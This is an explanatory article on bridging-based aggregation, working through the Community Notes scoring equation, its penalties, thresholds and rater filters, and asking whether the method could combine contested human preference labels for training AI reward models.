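# Bridging-based aggregation: using the Community Notes method to combine diverse raters' labels on AI outputs

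## Contested labels and the Community Notes rule

Bridging-based aggregation combines many people's judgments in a way that favours items supported by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which lets volunteers on the social network X (formerly Twitter) add short corrections to other people's posts. One volunteer writes a note, others rate it, and X displays it beneath the post only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful.

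Developers of AI language models face a related problem when they train on people's judgments of the models' answers, because those people often disagree and training requires a label. Developers usually take the majority vote or pool all the judgments. These methods are adequate when raters disagree out of carelessness, but they work less well for contested labels, which are judgments on which informed raters differ because their values or political views differ.

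### How raters' judgments train a language model

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater judged better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the three stages of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, raters compare pairs of responses. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model replaces the raters for all the responses that people don't have time to read, whatever it has learned about questions that raters disagree on passes into the language model.

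Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each response a number, r, and converts the gap between two responses into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to 75%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%.

Suppose three raters prefer response A and one prefers B. Under majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard practice, the developer records only the label A. The pair then looks the same as one on which all four raters agreed, and training pushes the predicted probability towards 100% in both cases. Pooling keeps the four labels as four training examples, so the best-fitting prediction becomes 75%. This is better in principle, but a pooled reward model is trained without any record of who disagreed with whom, so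 it can't distinguish a dissenter who misread the question from one who belongs to a quarter of the population that would object every time.

Both methods assume that aggregation recovers a true signal when raters disagree. This is reasonable for careless errors, because random mistakes cancel out as the number of raters grows. When raters disagree over values, adding raters only measures the make-up of the pool more precisely, and a company that recruits elsewhere will get a different answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises a more basic doubt, that some labels express no preference because the rater had none before being asked. No rule for combining labels, including bridging, can fix this.

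### How much raters disagree, and over what

In work first circulated in 2024, Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each response in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5. Excluding cases where nobody held more than a slight preference, they found that raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

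They then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Rater error was a minor cause. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters catch and others miss, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Length was a more common cause, at 38% and 44%, followed by formatting and ambiguous prompts. A pair could have several causes. Most of these disagreements are matters of taste, which are hardly contested labels in the strict sense. Disagreements about safety and refusals come closer. In MultiPref, raters often split over safety, such as whether a model should explain acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and over which of two refusals was better. A rule designed for political or moral division would therefore be relevant to only part of the disagreement in ordinary preference data.

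In the second half of the study, Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score such pairs. They trained several on top of an open Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. One model, trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where raters agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 where they held strong preferences in opposite directions. Pooling lowered confidence generally, from 79% to 67% on the agreed MultiPref pairs, but the models still favoured one response on divided pairs about as firmly as on agreed ones. A different kind of reward model, which predicts a spread of rewards for each response instead of a single number, was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

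*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares MultiPref's two groups of raters, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. That rate is a lower bound for the whole dataset, because raters tend to be unanimous on easier items. Across the whole dataset, the two experts rating an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The choice of group did not change the ranking of the six AI models, because item-level reversals largely cancel in an average. Jha conjectures that the reversals would still affect a reward model, which learns from individual items, but did not train one. Jha also had trouble finding suitable data. Of the four datasets examined, one had only one rater per conversation, and another had no rater identities, which rules out any method that depends on knowing which raters usually disagree.

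In a smaller study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether a single winner is the right target. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark responses to value-laden prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority support, so picking one winner would discard another that most raters accepted. But participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and at that rate three people answering at random would produce two or more majority-backed responses on about 80% of prompts. The result is good evidence that people will accept several answers to one question, but weak evidence that distinct groups support the different answers.

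The nearest direct test on labels that are contested in the strict sense comes from hate-speech data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values (2026)* found that classifiers trained on majority labels were overconfident at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, where raters disagreed. Each post had only three raters, so the data cannot show whether a dissenting rater had a different threshold or misread the post. The extension to reward models is explicitly a hypothesis. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* cites a survey of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied substantially more than language models' responses did.

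One repair already in use, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance (2026)*, is to keep the vote share as a "soft" label, counting each tie as half a vote for each side, so that a three-to-one split enters training as 75%. This addresses the complaint in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* that a reward model trained on combined labels cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split. But the soft label still doesn't show which groups the approving raters came from. If ten raters fall into two groups of five and six of them approve a response, the six might be one whole group plus one member of the other, or three from each. Community Notes treats these two cases differently, but the approval share is 60% in both.

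### How a note reaches the public

Anyone who has used X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record, may apply to contribute. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that newcomers can only rate notes. Their "rating impact" rises when their ratings match the verdict a note eventually receives and falls when they do not. Once it reaches five, they can also write notes, though they can lose this right. When Twitter introduced the scheme in 2022, it warned that it might temporarily lock out writers whose notes repeatedly ended up as Not Helpful. Contributors use pseudonyms. The team dropped real names during the pilot, after participants objected to having theirs attached to notes such as a correction of the President.

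Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the Community Notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to a count cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026).

A rater has three options: helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful. The form also asks for reasons, such as the quality of the sources. From these ratings the scoring program assigns each note one of three verdicts:

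- **Needs More Ratings** is where every note starts and where a note stays while the evidence is thin or divided. Only contributors can see it.
- **Helpful** puts the note beneath the post, for every reader.
- **Not Helpful** keeps it from the public and counts against its author.

A note's status can change as ratings come in. Columbia Journalism Review reports on a note that became Helpful about three hours after it appeared and lost that status roughly a day later, after a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it down. X publishes the code and the ratings so that outsiders can rerun the calculation, and the Community Notes team says it has never altered the status of an individual note.

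The first verdict on the list allows Community Notes to leave a case undecided. Majority voting has no equivalent, because a vote between two responses produces a winner however narrow the margin.

### From an 84% vote to a bridging rule

The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a US pilot that opened with 500 participants. Readers had to visit a separate site to see the notes. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the people who built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that it did not use bridging at that stage. A note counted as valid if 84% of its ratings were "helpful".

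That rule is open to abuse. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) gives five ratings as the minimum for a verdict, and with only five ratings, all of them must be favorable to meet an 84% bar. Five friends could therefore push a note through before anyone else noticed it, and one opponent among the first five raters could hold it back. Popularity also didn't guarantee accuracy. Within weeks of the launch, Poynter (2021) found a note that supported a debunked claim about the 2020 election and had the highest helpfulness score of any note on its tweet.

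Raters did not need to conspire for the vote to go wrong, because many of them were already judging by party. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives the figures that Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand obtained from the pilot's data:

| | Share of Democrats' notes rated helpful | Share of Republicans' notes rated helpful |
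|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republican raters | 25.9% | 87.1% |

The two groups of raters ranked the parties' notes in opposite orders. If one party had merely written worse notes, both groups would have rated that party lower. An average Republican note clears the 84% bar with 87% when only Republicans rate it, but if one rater in ten is a Democrat, the share drops to about 83% and the note fails. The verdict therefore depends on who rates the note, and that was far from random, since people who followed a tweet's author were more likely to rate the notes on it. Moving the bar would not have solved this, because a higher bar lets a small hostile group block a note and a lower one lets a large group publish on its own. Partisanship was still useful in some ways. When professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that participants had flagged, at least one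 of them agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases.

The team wanted a rule that would still work after its code and data were fully published, and Baxter and colleagues say that this ruled out naively adding up votes. The team spent a good deal of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for weighting search results, but a bridging rule did best in its tests. This rule looks for notes that people find helpful despite having disagreed in their earlier ratings. The program infers the line of disagreement from the ratings alone, without being given raters' party affiliations. This is difficult because the ratings are sparse. After 45 weeks the pilot had 7,544 raters and 15,368 notes, and only about one in 700 of the possible rater–note pairs had a rating. The program handles the missing ratings with matrix factorization, which explains each rating by a few fitted numbers for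 the rater and the note. One of these numbers places raters and notes along the main line of disagreement, and raters on the same side of zero form a camp. Another measures the approval of a note that neither viewpoint nor raters' general leniency explains, and the verdict on the note depends on this number. Twitter extended the notes to all users in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

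The wider idea got its name at about the same time. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Aviv Ovadya defined the term as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides. He contrasted this with engagement-based ranking, the usual practice of social media feeds, which promotes whatever attracts attention and so, he argued, rewards divisiveness. The brief is about what platforms show their users, but the definition fits any system that chooses among items based on many people's reactions. Wojcik and colleagues, who had developed their rule independently, adopted the term.

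By September 2026, Meta had run a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States for about a year and a half and had begun tests in sixteen Latin American countries, as Mündges reports. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note appears only when people who disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, which is close to X's condition.

To apply this method to AI outputs, model responses can take the place of notes, and the people who rate them can take the place of contributors. Baxter and colleagues defend their rule partly by arguing that polarized raters tend to agree only on notes that are also accurate. A note about the date of a video can be accurate or inaccurate, but no such fact settles whether a response on abortion is fair or a refusal is too cautious, so the rule would have to rely more on agreement between camps. Could that agreement, rather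 than majority preference, turn contested judgments of model outputs into usable labels?

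## Fitting the model that separates viewpoint from helpfulness

The program measures agreement between camps by fitting one equation to the ratings. Whether that agreement can serve as a label depends on the equation and how the program fits it.

### What goes into a predicted rating

The program counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The middle option is rare. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by researchers at Stanford and X, counted 126.9 million ratings in the data X had released by January 2025, and only 3.1% of them were "somewhat helpful". The model predicts each rating as the sum of four terms:

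predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here u marks a rater (a "user") and n marks a note.

- **μ** is a single number for the whole dataset. It reflects how ready raters in general are to call a note helpful.
- **i_u** is the rater's leniency, which is high for people who approve of most notes and low for harsh raters.
- **i_n** is the note's bridging score, the approval that remains once the other terms have explained what they can.
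- **f_u × f_n** is the effect of viewpoint. The rater and the note each have a position on the main line of disagreement. If both lie on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they lie on opposite sides, it goes down.

Selvam and colleagues put both μ and the average rater's leniency at 0.17. If a note has a bridging score of 0.3 and a factor of −0.4, the last term for an average rater with a viewpoint of 0.5 is −0.2, and the predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.44. For an equally lenient rater at −0.5, the last term is +0.2 and the predicted rating is 0.84. If the note's factor were zero, the predicted ratings would be the same, because viewpoint would not affect how people rated the note.

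The model has to estimate many values from the ratings. In the pilot data, Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 124,241 ratings from 3,261 raters on 7,088 notes. With μ and two numbers for each rater and note, the model has 20,699 values to estimate, or about six ratings per value. They therefore used only one viewpoint number for each rater and note, having found that a second barely improved the predictions.

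### Why approval has to get past viewpoint first

To find the values, the program minimizes a loss, which is a total that grows with prediction errors and with the size of the fitted numbers. For every rating that exists, it adds up

(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The program fits the model by gradient descent. It starts with rough values and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. Missing ratings add nothing to the loss, so skipping a note doesn't count as rating it helpful or unhelpful.

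The two terms after the squared error are penalties. Without them, the fit would be unstable because a note with two or three ratings could take almost any score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that such a penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the value is close to zero. The estimate stays near zero until there are enough ratings to outweigh that prior.

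The penalty on the intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) is five times the penalty on the factors. Suppose everyone who has rated a note belongs to one camp and approves of it. The note may be good or may just appeal to that camp, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Because a high bridging score is penalized more than a large factor, the fitted model explains the approval mostly by viewpoint. The note can get a high bridging score only when raters in different positions approve of it, because then no single factor can account for all the approval.

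Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they considered it worse to display a poor note than to miss a good one. They thought poor notes could harm both the community and its reputation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which reran X's published code, used the same equation with the same 0.15 penalty, still five times the penalty on the factors.

After fitting the model, the program compares i_n with fixed thresholds. A note is rated Helpful if it scores at least 0.40. The original limit for Not Helpful was −0.08, and Selvam and colleagues use −0.05 for the later system. Notes that score in between stay at Needs More Ratings. In the January 2025 data, 7.9% of notes were Helpful, 4.0% were Not Helpful and 88.1% were at Needs More Ratings. Half of the recent notes that Selvam and colleagues studied scored below 0.24.

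X also uses the note's factor to decide its status. A Helpful note must have a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever its bridging score. The threshold for Not Helpful falls further below −0.05 as the factor moves away from zero, which makes it harder for one camp to get a note marked Not Helpful when the other camp likes it.

### Scoring one note by fitting a line

The full calculation estimates all the values together, but a simpler version shows how an individual note gets its score. A rater's leniency and viewpoint depend mostly on the other notes that person has rated, so one can hold them fixed and ask what values suit a single note. Subtract μ and i_u from each rating. According to the model, what remains should be

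adjusted rating = i_n + f_n × f_u

As Selvam and colleagues note, this is the equation of a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and adjusted rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's factor, and its height at a viewpoint of zero is the bridging score. A steep line means that one camp likes the note and the other does not. If the line is flat and high, both camps like it. The approval share is the average of the ratings, regardless of viewpoint.

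The penalties pull the line slightly towards zero. If they count once per rating, as in the loss above, the score has an exact formula. Write x for a rater's viewpoint and y for the adjusted rating, and let a bar mean the average over the note's raters (so that the bar in x̄² applies to x before squaring). Then

i_n = [(mean of x² + 0.03) × ȳ − x̄ × (mean of xy)] / [(mean of x² + 0.03) × 1.15 − x̄²]

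In a simple example, two camps of equal size sit at +1 and −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. An approval then becomes an adjusted rating of 0.8, and a rejection becomes −0.2. x̄ is zero, so the formula reduces to ȳ / 1.15. If 80% of each camp approve a note, ȳ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the score is 0.6 / 1.15 = 0.52. If 70% of each camp approve, the score is 0.5 / 1.15 = 0.43, so the note passes the threshold in both cases.

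Now suppose that 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and all approve, while the other 20 all reject the note. The average viewpoint is 0.6, the average adjusted rating is 0.6, and the average of their product is 0.68. So

i_n = (1.03 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.68) / (1.03 × 1.15 − 0.36) = 0.21 / 0.8245 = 0.25

Goyal and colleagues give another description of the bridging score, which can be used to check the result. With the slope fixed, the score is the average rating after removing leniency and viewpoint, shrunk a little by the penalty. The slope here is 0.512, so removing viewpoint leaves 0.8 − 0.512 = 0.288 for the majority's ratings and −0.2 + 0.512 = 0.312 for the minority's. The average over all 100 raters is 0.293, and dividing by 1.15 to apply the penalty gives 0.25 again.

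The table extends the example to other mixes of 100 raters.

| Raters in each camp | Approval in each camp | Approval share | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 80% and 80% | 80% | 0.52 |
| 50 and 50 | 70% and 70% | 70% | 0.43 |
| 50 and 50 | 100% and 0% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 80 and 20 | 100% and 0% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 95 and 5 | 100% and 0% | 95% | 0.21 |
| 100 and 0 | 100%, nobody to ask | 100% | 0.13 |

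A note with 70% approval can pass while one with 95% fails. When the camps are completely opposed, adding raters from the approving camp raises a note's approval share but slightly lowers its bridging score.

A note can pass without a majority in each camp. When the camps are the same size, the score depends only on the overall approval share, and the threshold of 0.40 corresponds to 66% approval. That could be 66% of each camp, or all of one camp and 32% of the other. In the second case the slope is 0.33, so the note also meets the limit on its factor. The rule favours agreement, but strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other. Anyone who wants majority approval in every camp has to add that as a separate condition.

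The passing percentages also depend on the baseline of 0.2, which was chosen for convenience. With Selvam and colleagues' reported averages, μ + i_u would be 0.34. A note with 80% approval in both camps would then score exactly 0.40, and one with 70% would fail at 0.31. The note with 95% approval would fall to 0.13. The ranking stays the same, but the approval needed to pass rises by 14 percentage points.

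According to Selvam and colleagues, X multiplies its penalties by the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset, instead of by the note's own count. The January 2025 figures give an average of about 69. If X's multiplier were 69, the notes with 80% and 70% in equal camps would score 0.54 and 0.45, and the notes with 80 against 20 and 95 against 5 would score 0.27 and 0.23. All four verdicts would stay the same.

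The difference is much larger for notes with few ratings. If penalties count once per rating, ten raters and ten thousand produce the same score when their ratings are in the same proportions. Under X's convention, the penalty is a fixed amount, so it has less effect as ratings accumulate. With ten raters split equally between two camps, 80% approval in each would score only 0.30, and the note would need about 21 ratings to reach 0.40. A developer who copies the thresholds but not the scaling would therefore be applying a different rule.

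### When one camp is nearly absent

In the 95-against-5 example, a member of the small camp who switches from rejection to approval raises the score by about 0.05, roughly fifteen times as much as a member of the large camp. If all five approved instead of rejecting, the score would rise from 0.21 to 0.47. Four approvals would give 0.42 and three would give 0.37. The threshold for showing the note lies between those scores, so one person can decide whether it appears. In two equal camps of 50, every rater moves the score by the same amount, about 0.009.

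This happens because the model fits a line. If 95 points sit at one end and five at the other, the five determine the line's position at their end, so a small change in them tilts it. The score doesn't show whether those five are a fair sample of their camp. X guards against the worst cases by requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero before a note can appear.

When no raters come from the other camp, the estimate is even weaker. All 100 points lie at +1, so the ratings determine only the line's height there, about 0.78. The penalties determine how that height is divided between the bridging score, which gets 0.13, and the slope, which gets 0.65. If the intercept penalty were 0.03, the same as the slope penalty, each would get 0.39. A bridging score of 0.13 is therefore no evidence that the note is weak, since it mainly reflects a setting the designers chose.

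When raters are clustered, a vote against a note can also raise its score more than a vote in favour, a result Selvam and colleagues derived from the geometry. On the assumptions of the worked example, a note approved by ten raters at −0.5 scores 0.33. Then a rater at −1, further out on the same side, rejects it. The line had been rising towards that end, and the rejection pulls it down there. This almost flattens the line and raises its height at zero, so the score becomes 0.57. An approval from the same rater would have raised the score only to 0.39. Selvam and colleagues call this property arguably undesirable. It requires tightly bunched raters and an outlier beyond them, so a wide spread of viewpoints prevents it.

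### What the ratings can and cannot determine

Some features of the fitted values come from the ratings, while others are conventions or effects of the penalties. The direction of the axis is a convention because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, reversing the sign of every rater's viewpoint and every note's factor leaves all the products unchanged. A positive value therefore has no fixed political meaning, and two runs on the same data can produce mirror images. The fit also doesn't show what the axis represents. Selvam and colleagues report that on X it typically corresponds to political orientation, but people learn this by looking at which raters and notes are at each end. Among raters of AI responses, the main disagreement might be about length or formatting.

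The predictions don't determine the scale of the axis either, since doubling every viewpoint and halving every factor would leave them unchanged. The penalties fix the scale because their total is smallest at one balance between viewpoints and factors, so a viewpoint of 0.5 has meaning only within the fit that produced it. The thresholds are also specific to a given set of penalties and pool of ratings.

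The position of zero matters more, because the bridging score is the height of the line at that point. If every rater moves up the axis by an amount c, and each note's bridging score drops by c times the note's factor, the two changes cancel and every predicted rating stays the same. The ratings alone therefore cannot determine which viewpoint is neutral.

In the example with 80 raters against 20, zero lay midway between the camps by assumption. Without the penalties, the line's height is 0.3 there and 0.6 at the position of the average rater, which is closer to the large camp. The 0.6 equals the approval share of 80% minus the baseline of 0.2, so a rule that put zero at the average rater would amount to a plain vote on that note. In the actual fit, the position of zero depends on the penalties and on the mix of raters and notes. The penalty on viewpoints pulls zero towards the average rater,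 and the penalty on bridging scores pulls it towards the position where those scores are small overall. Anyone with a lopsided pool should check where the camps fall before treating the height at zero as common ground.

A new rater's viewpoint starts at zero, and the penalty keeps it there until their ratings give a reason to move it. The program therefore treats newcomers as neutral when it has no information about them. Goyal and colleagues see both a strength and a vulnerability in this. Without the penalty, the estimates for people with few ratings would be mostly noise. But an apparently neutral rater's approval can count for more than one from the large camp. In the example with 95 against 5, one more approval from the large camp leaves the score at 0.21, while one from a newcomer at zero raises it by about 0.015. If that newcomer really belongs to the large camp, the approval counts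 for too much.

### The same model in a recommender

The equation comes from recommender systems, which predict what each person will like. Matrix factorization became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. *Latent Factor Models*, a chapter in an online data-science textbook from Harvard, gives a simple version. It places mob films and romances at opposite ends of one factor, then fits a line for each viewer. The slope of the line measures how much that viewer prefers one genre to the other. Scoring notes reverses the roles by fixing the raters' positions and fitting a line for each note.

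Recommenders and Community Notes also use different parts of the result. A recommender uses the complete prediction, including f_u × f_n, because that product makes the prediction personal. In the 80-against-20 example, the model predicts a rating of 0.97 from the large camp and −0.06 from the small one, so a recommender would show the note to the first group and hide it from the second. Community Notes also estimates the viewpoint term, but leaves it out of the score and keeps i_n, which is one number for everybody. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual purpose of the method.

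Developers who fit this model to ratings of AI responses could use the full prediction to help an AI give each user the kind of answer that user's camp prefers, or use the bridging score to identify answers to give to everyone. Both come from the same fit, so the choice depends on what the product is for.

### How X handles uncertain scores

A note's score does not show how much evidence it rests on, so X's program tests some scores by adding imaginary ratings. It adds one extreme rating from an invented rater to the note's real ratings, fits the note again, and repeats this with different invented raters. The highest and lowest results give a rough range. Community Notes marks a note Not Helpful if even the highest score is below −0.04.

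If ten raters in two equal camps all reject a note, the note scores −0.17 under the worked example's assumptions. Adding one imaginary approval from a neutral rater raises the score to −0.09. With 100 raters, the same addition changes the score by less than 0.01. The test measures how easily one more rater could change the result, but it cannot correct for a biased set of raters.

Some notes stay undecided even though both camps plainly dislike them. With the baseline of 0.34, a note that only 30% of each camp approve scores −0.03, which is above the −0.05 limit for Not Helpful. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the program's public documentation, describes a rule that X added in February 2025 for such cases. The rule averages the ratings on each side of zero directly, without using the height of a line, and needs at least three raters from each side. A note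 becomes Not Helpful if both averages are 0.4 or lower and their mean is 0.3 or lower.

For approvals, X relies mainly on waiting. Every note that reaches the Helpful threshold stays hidden for at least 30 more minutes to collect more ratings. A separate statistical model estimates whether the note would later lose its status and can extend the delay to 180 minutes. Its inputs include the number of each kind of rating from people with viewpoint scores above 0.3, below −0.3 and in between, how widely the approving raters are spread, whether the ratings arrived in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post. X set the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that eventually settle as Helpful. The model affects only the timing, since the bridging score still determines the note's status.

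A small margin keeps notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing. Selvam and colleagues explain that a note that became Helpful at 0.40 may have to fall below 0.39 before it disappears. A note needs the higher score of 0.50 if raters attach many negative tags to it, for instance because its sources are missing or unreliable. X locks a note's status after two weeks.

X also runs the calculation several times on different parts of the data, because one axis may not suit every country or subject. The Core model covers areas where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States, using ratings from people in those areas on notes that got most of their ratings there. The Expansion model covers areas where the program arrived more recently. Topic models use only the notes and ratings on a particular subject, so a rater can have a different position on, say, a foreign war than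 on domestic politics. X assigns posts to topics by keyword, then uses a trained classifier to sort posts that lack the keywords.

All these models use the same equation and penalties. The Core model runs the factorization twice and filters the raters in between. The topic models skip this filter because it would remove too many ratings from their smaller datasets. Narrowing the subject also leaves less evidence about each rater's position, so a topic model can again have too little data. In March 2025, X began giving extra time to notes that qualify as Helpful but whose topic model has too few ratings for a confident result. After the models run, the program reconciles their results into one status for each note.

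## Deciding whose ratings count and resisting coordination

The program fits the Core model twice. Between the fits, it removes raters whose early ratings matched the first fit's verdicts too rarely. It uses those verdicts because the notes have no answer key.

### The 66% filter

In the original version, which Wojcik and colleagues describe, the program first fits the model to all the ratings and gives each note a provisional verdict. It then calculates how often each rater's judgments matched the provisional verdicts of Helpful or Not Helpful. The program removes raters who matched less than 66% of the time and fits the model again to get the final verdicts.

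Only early ratings count towards the match rate. In the pilot, these were the first five ratings on a note, if made within 48 hours of its creation. A note needed five ratings to get a verdict, and Twitter published ratings after 48 hours, so early raters could not copy the outcome. A later version, set out in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, generally counts any rating made in the first 48 hours and before the note's first verdict. It also deducts ten matches for each seriously abusive note the rater called helpful.

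The rule is strict for raters with few counted ratings. Someone with one or two fails after a single mismatch, and someone with five fails after two. Raters who also write notes must have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, and their notes must have an average bridging score of at least 0.05. Together, the filters removed about half of the pilot's raters and about half of its ratings, and reduced the number of scored notes from 7,088 to 5,787.

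The filter rewards agreement with the bridging verdict rather than with the majority. Notes that divide the camps mostly stay at Needs More Ratings, where they don't affect anyone's match rate. But a note can become Helpful with uneven support. With two equal camps and the baseline of 0.2 from the earlier worked example, a note that 90% of one camp and 42% of the other approve just reaches the 0.40 threshold. It then counts as a mismatch for 58% of raters in the second camp and 10% in the first. If many verdicts were like this, the filter would mainly remove dissenters in the second camp. That camp's remaining raters would be those who tend to agree with the first camp, so the second fit would overstate agreement between the camps.

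### Do raters start to conform?

People who know they are rewarded for matching the verdict may start to rate the way they expect it to go. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect around Twitter's introduction of Rating Impact in September 2022. Rating Impact is the score that determines who may write notes. It is separate from the 66% filter, but it also compares people's ratings with the eventual verdict. The study reran the published code week by week on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after October 1.

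Several measures moved in the expected direction. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' average distance from zero on the viewpoint factor fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the viewpoint term, f_u × f_n, fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Over the same period, the share of tweets with a note that became Helpful rose from 6% to 20% on uncontroversial topics, but from 6% to 13% on controversial ones.

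The cause is hard to isolate because Twitter opened the notes to all its US users and Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the program relaxed its definition of Helpful at around the same time. Distances from zero are also hard to compare between fits, because the scale of the axis depends on the data and the penalties. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address the change in membership by comparing established raters with newcomers. The established raters moved further towards the larger camp, by 0.053. But newcomers are an imperfect comparison group, because their estimates start at zero and shift as their ratings accumulate.

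Another result fits the conformity explanation poorly. The model's average squared error on the ratings it was fitted to more than doubled, from 0.049 to 0.106. Ratings should have become easier to fit if raters were all leaning towards the same expected verdict. A change in who was rating, or in what they were rating, would explain the increase at least as well. The study makes conformity plausible but doesn't establish that Rating Impact caused it.

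The paper models conformity by assuming that people report a weighted average of their own judgment and the verdict they expect. For example, someone who judges a note at 0.2 but expects a verdict of 0.9 would report 0.41 if their own judgment had 70% of the weight. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the fitted score then stays wrong for at least one note, however many ratings arrive. Moderate members of the smaller camp can also end up on the wrong side of zero, which would distort any rule that counts approvals from each side.

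The proposed remedy is to weight raters by how predictable they are. The program fits the usual model, measures the gap between each actual and predicted rating, and averages the squared gaps for each rater. It then fits the model again, giving each rater a weight of one divided by that average. A rater who is typically 0.1 away from the prediction has an average of 0.01 and a weight of 100. One who is typically 0.4 away has a weight of 6.25, a sixteenth as much. Someone who disagrees with the majority predictably keeps their influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the mean error of predictions for the following week by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

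Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that these weights give the most precise scores if everyone reports honestly. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether the remedy would stop people from conforming.

Goyal and colleagues raise the more basic objection that weighting by predictability favours the wrong people. A pure partisan is easy to predict because viewpoint explains nearly all of their ratings. So is someone who calls every note helpful, because the leniency term accounts for that. A careful rater whose opinions don't fit on a single axis looks erratic and loses weight. When Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights on 2024 data, the weights rose sharply with a rater's distance from zero on the viewpoint axis. A bridging rule that used them would give its most partisan raters the most influence.

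### Weighting raters by sensitivity to quality

The alternative that Goyal and colleagues propose, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization, changes one term of the original equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The new number, ρ_u, is the rater's sensitivity to quality. It can't be negative, and a penalty pulls it towards 1. If it is 1 for everyone, the equation is the original one. To estimate it, the program subtracts μ, leniency and viewpoint from each of a person's ratings and checks how closely the remainders follow the notes' bridging scores. Without the penalty, the formula is

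ρ_u = sum of (remainder × i_n) / sum of i_n²

with a minimum of zero. Suppose someone has rated two notes with bridging scores of 0.5 and −0.3. If the remainders are also 0.5 and −0.3, ρ_u is 1. If both remainders are 0.1, ρ_u is 0.02 / 0.34, or about 0.06, because this person reacts in the same way to a good note and a bad one. Partisans get a low value too, since little is left of their ratings after the program subtracts viewpoint.

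Each remainder then counts towards the note's score in proportion to the rater's ρ_u. Because the scores and the sensitivities depend on each other, the program alternates between estimating one and the other for five rounds.

Goyal and colleagues tested the model on 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters' influence hardly changed, with a median sensitivity of 1.01 and only the lowest 1% of raters at 0.48 or less. To check whether sensitivity is a stable trait, the researchers split each person's ratings randomly in half and calculated a simpler estimate of sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50. Someone who rates a few dozen AI responses would therefore get a weight that is largely noise.

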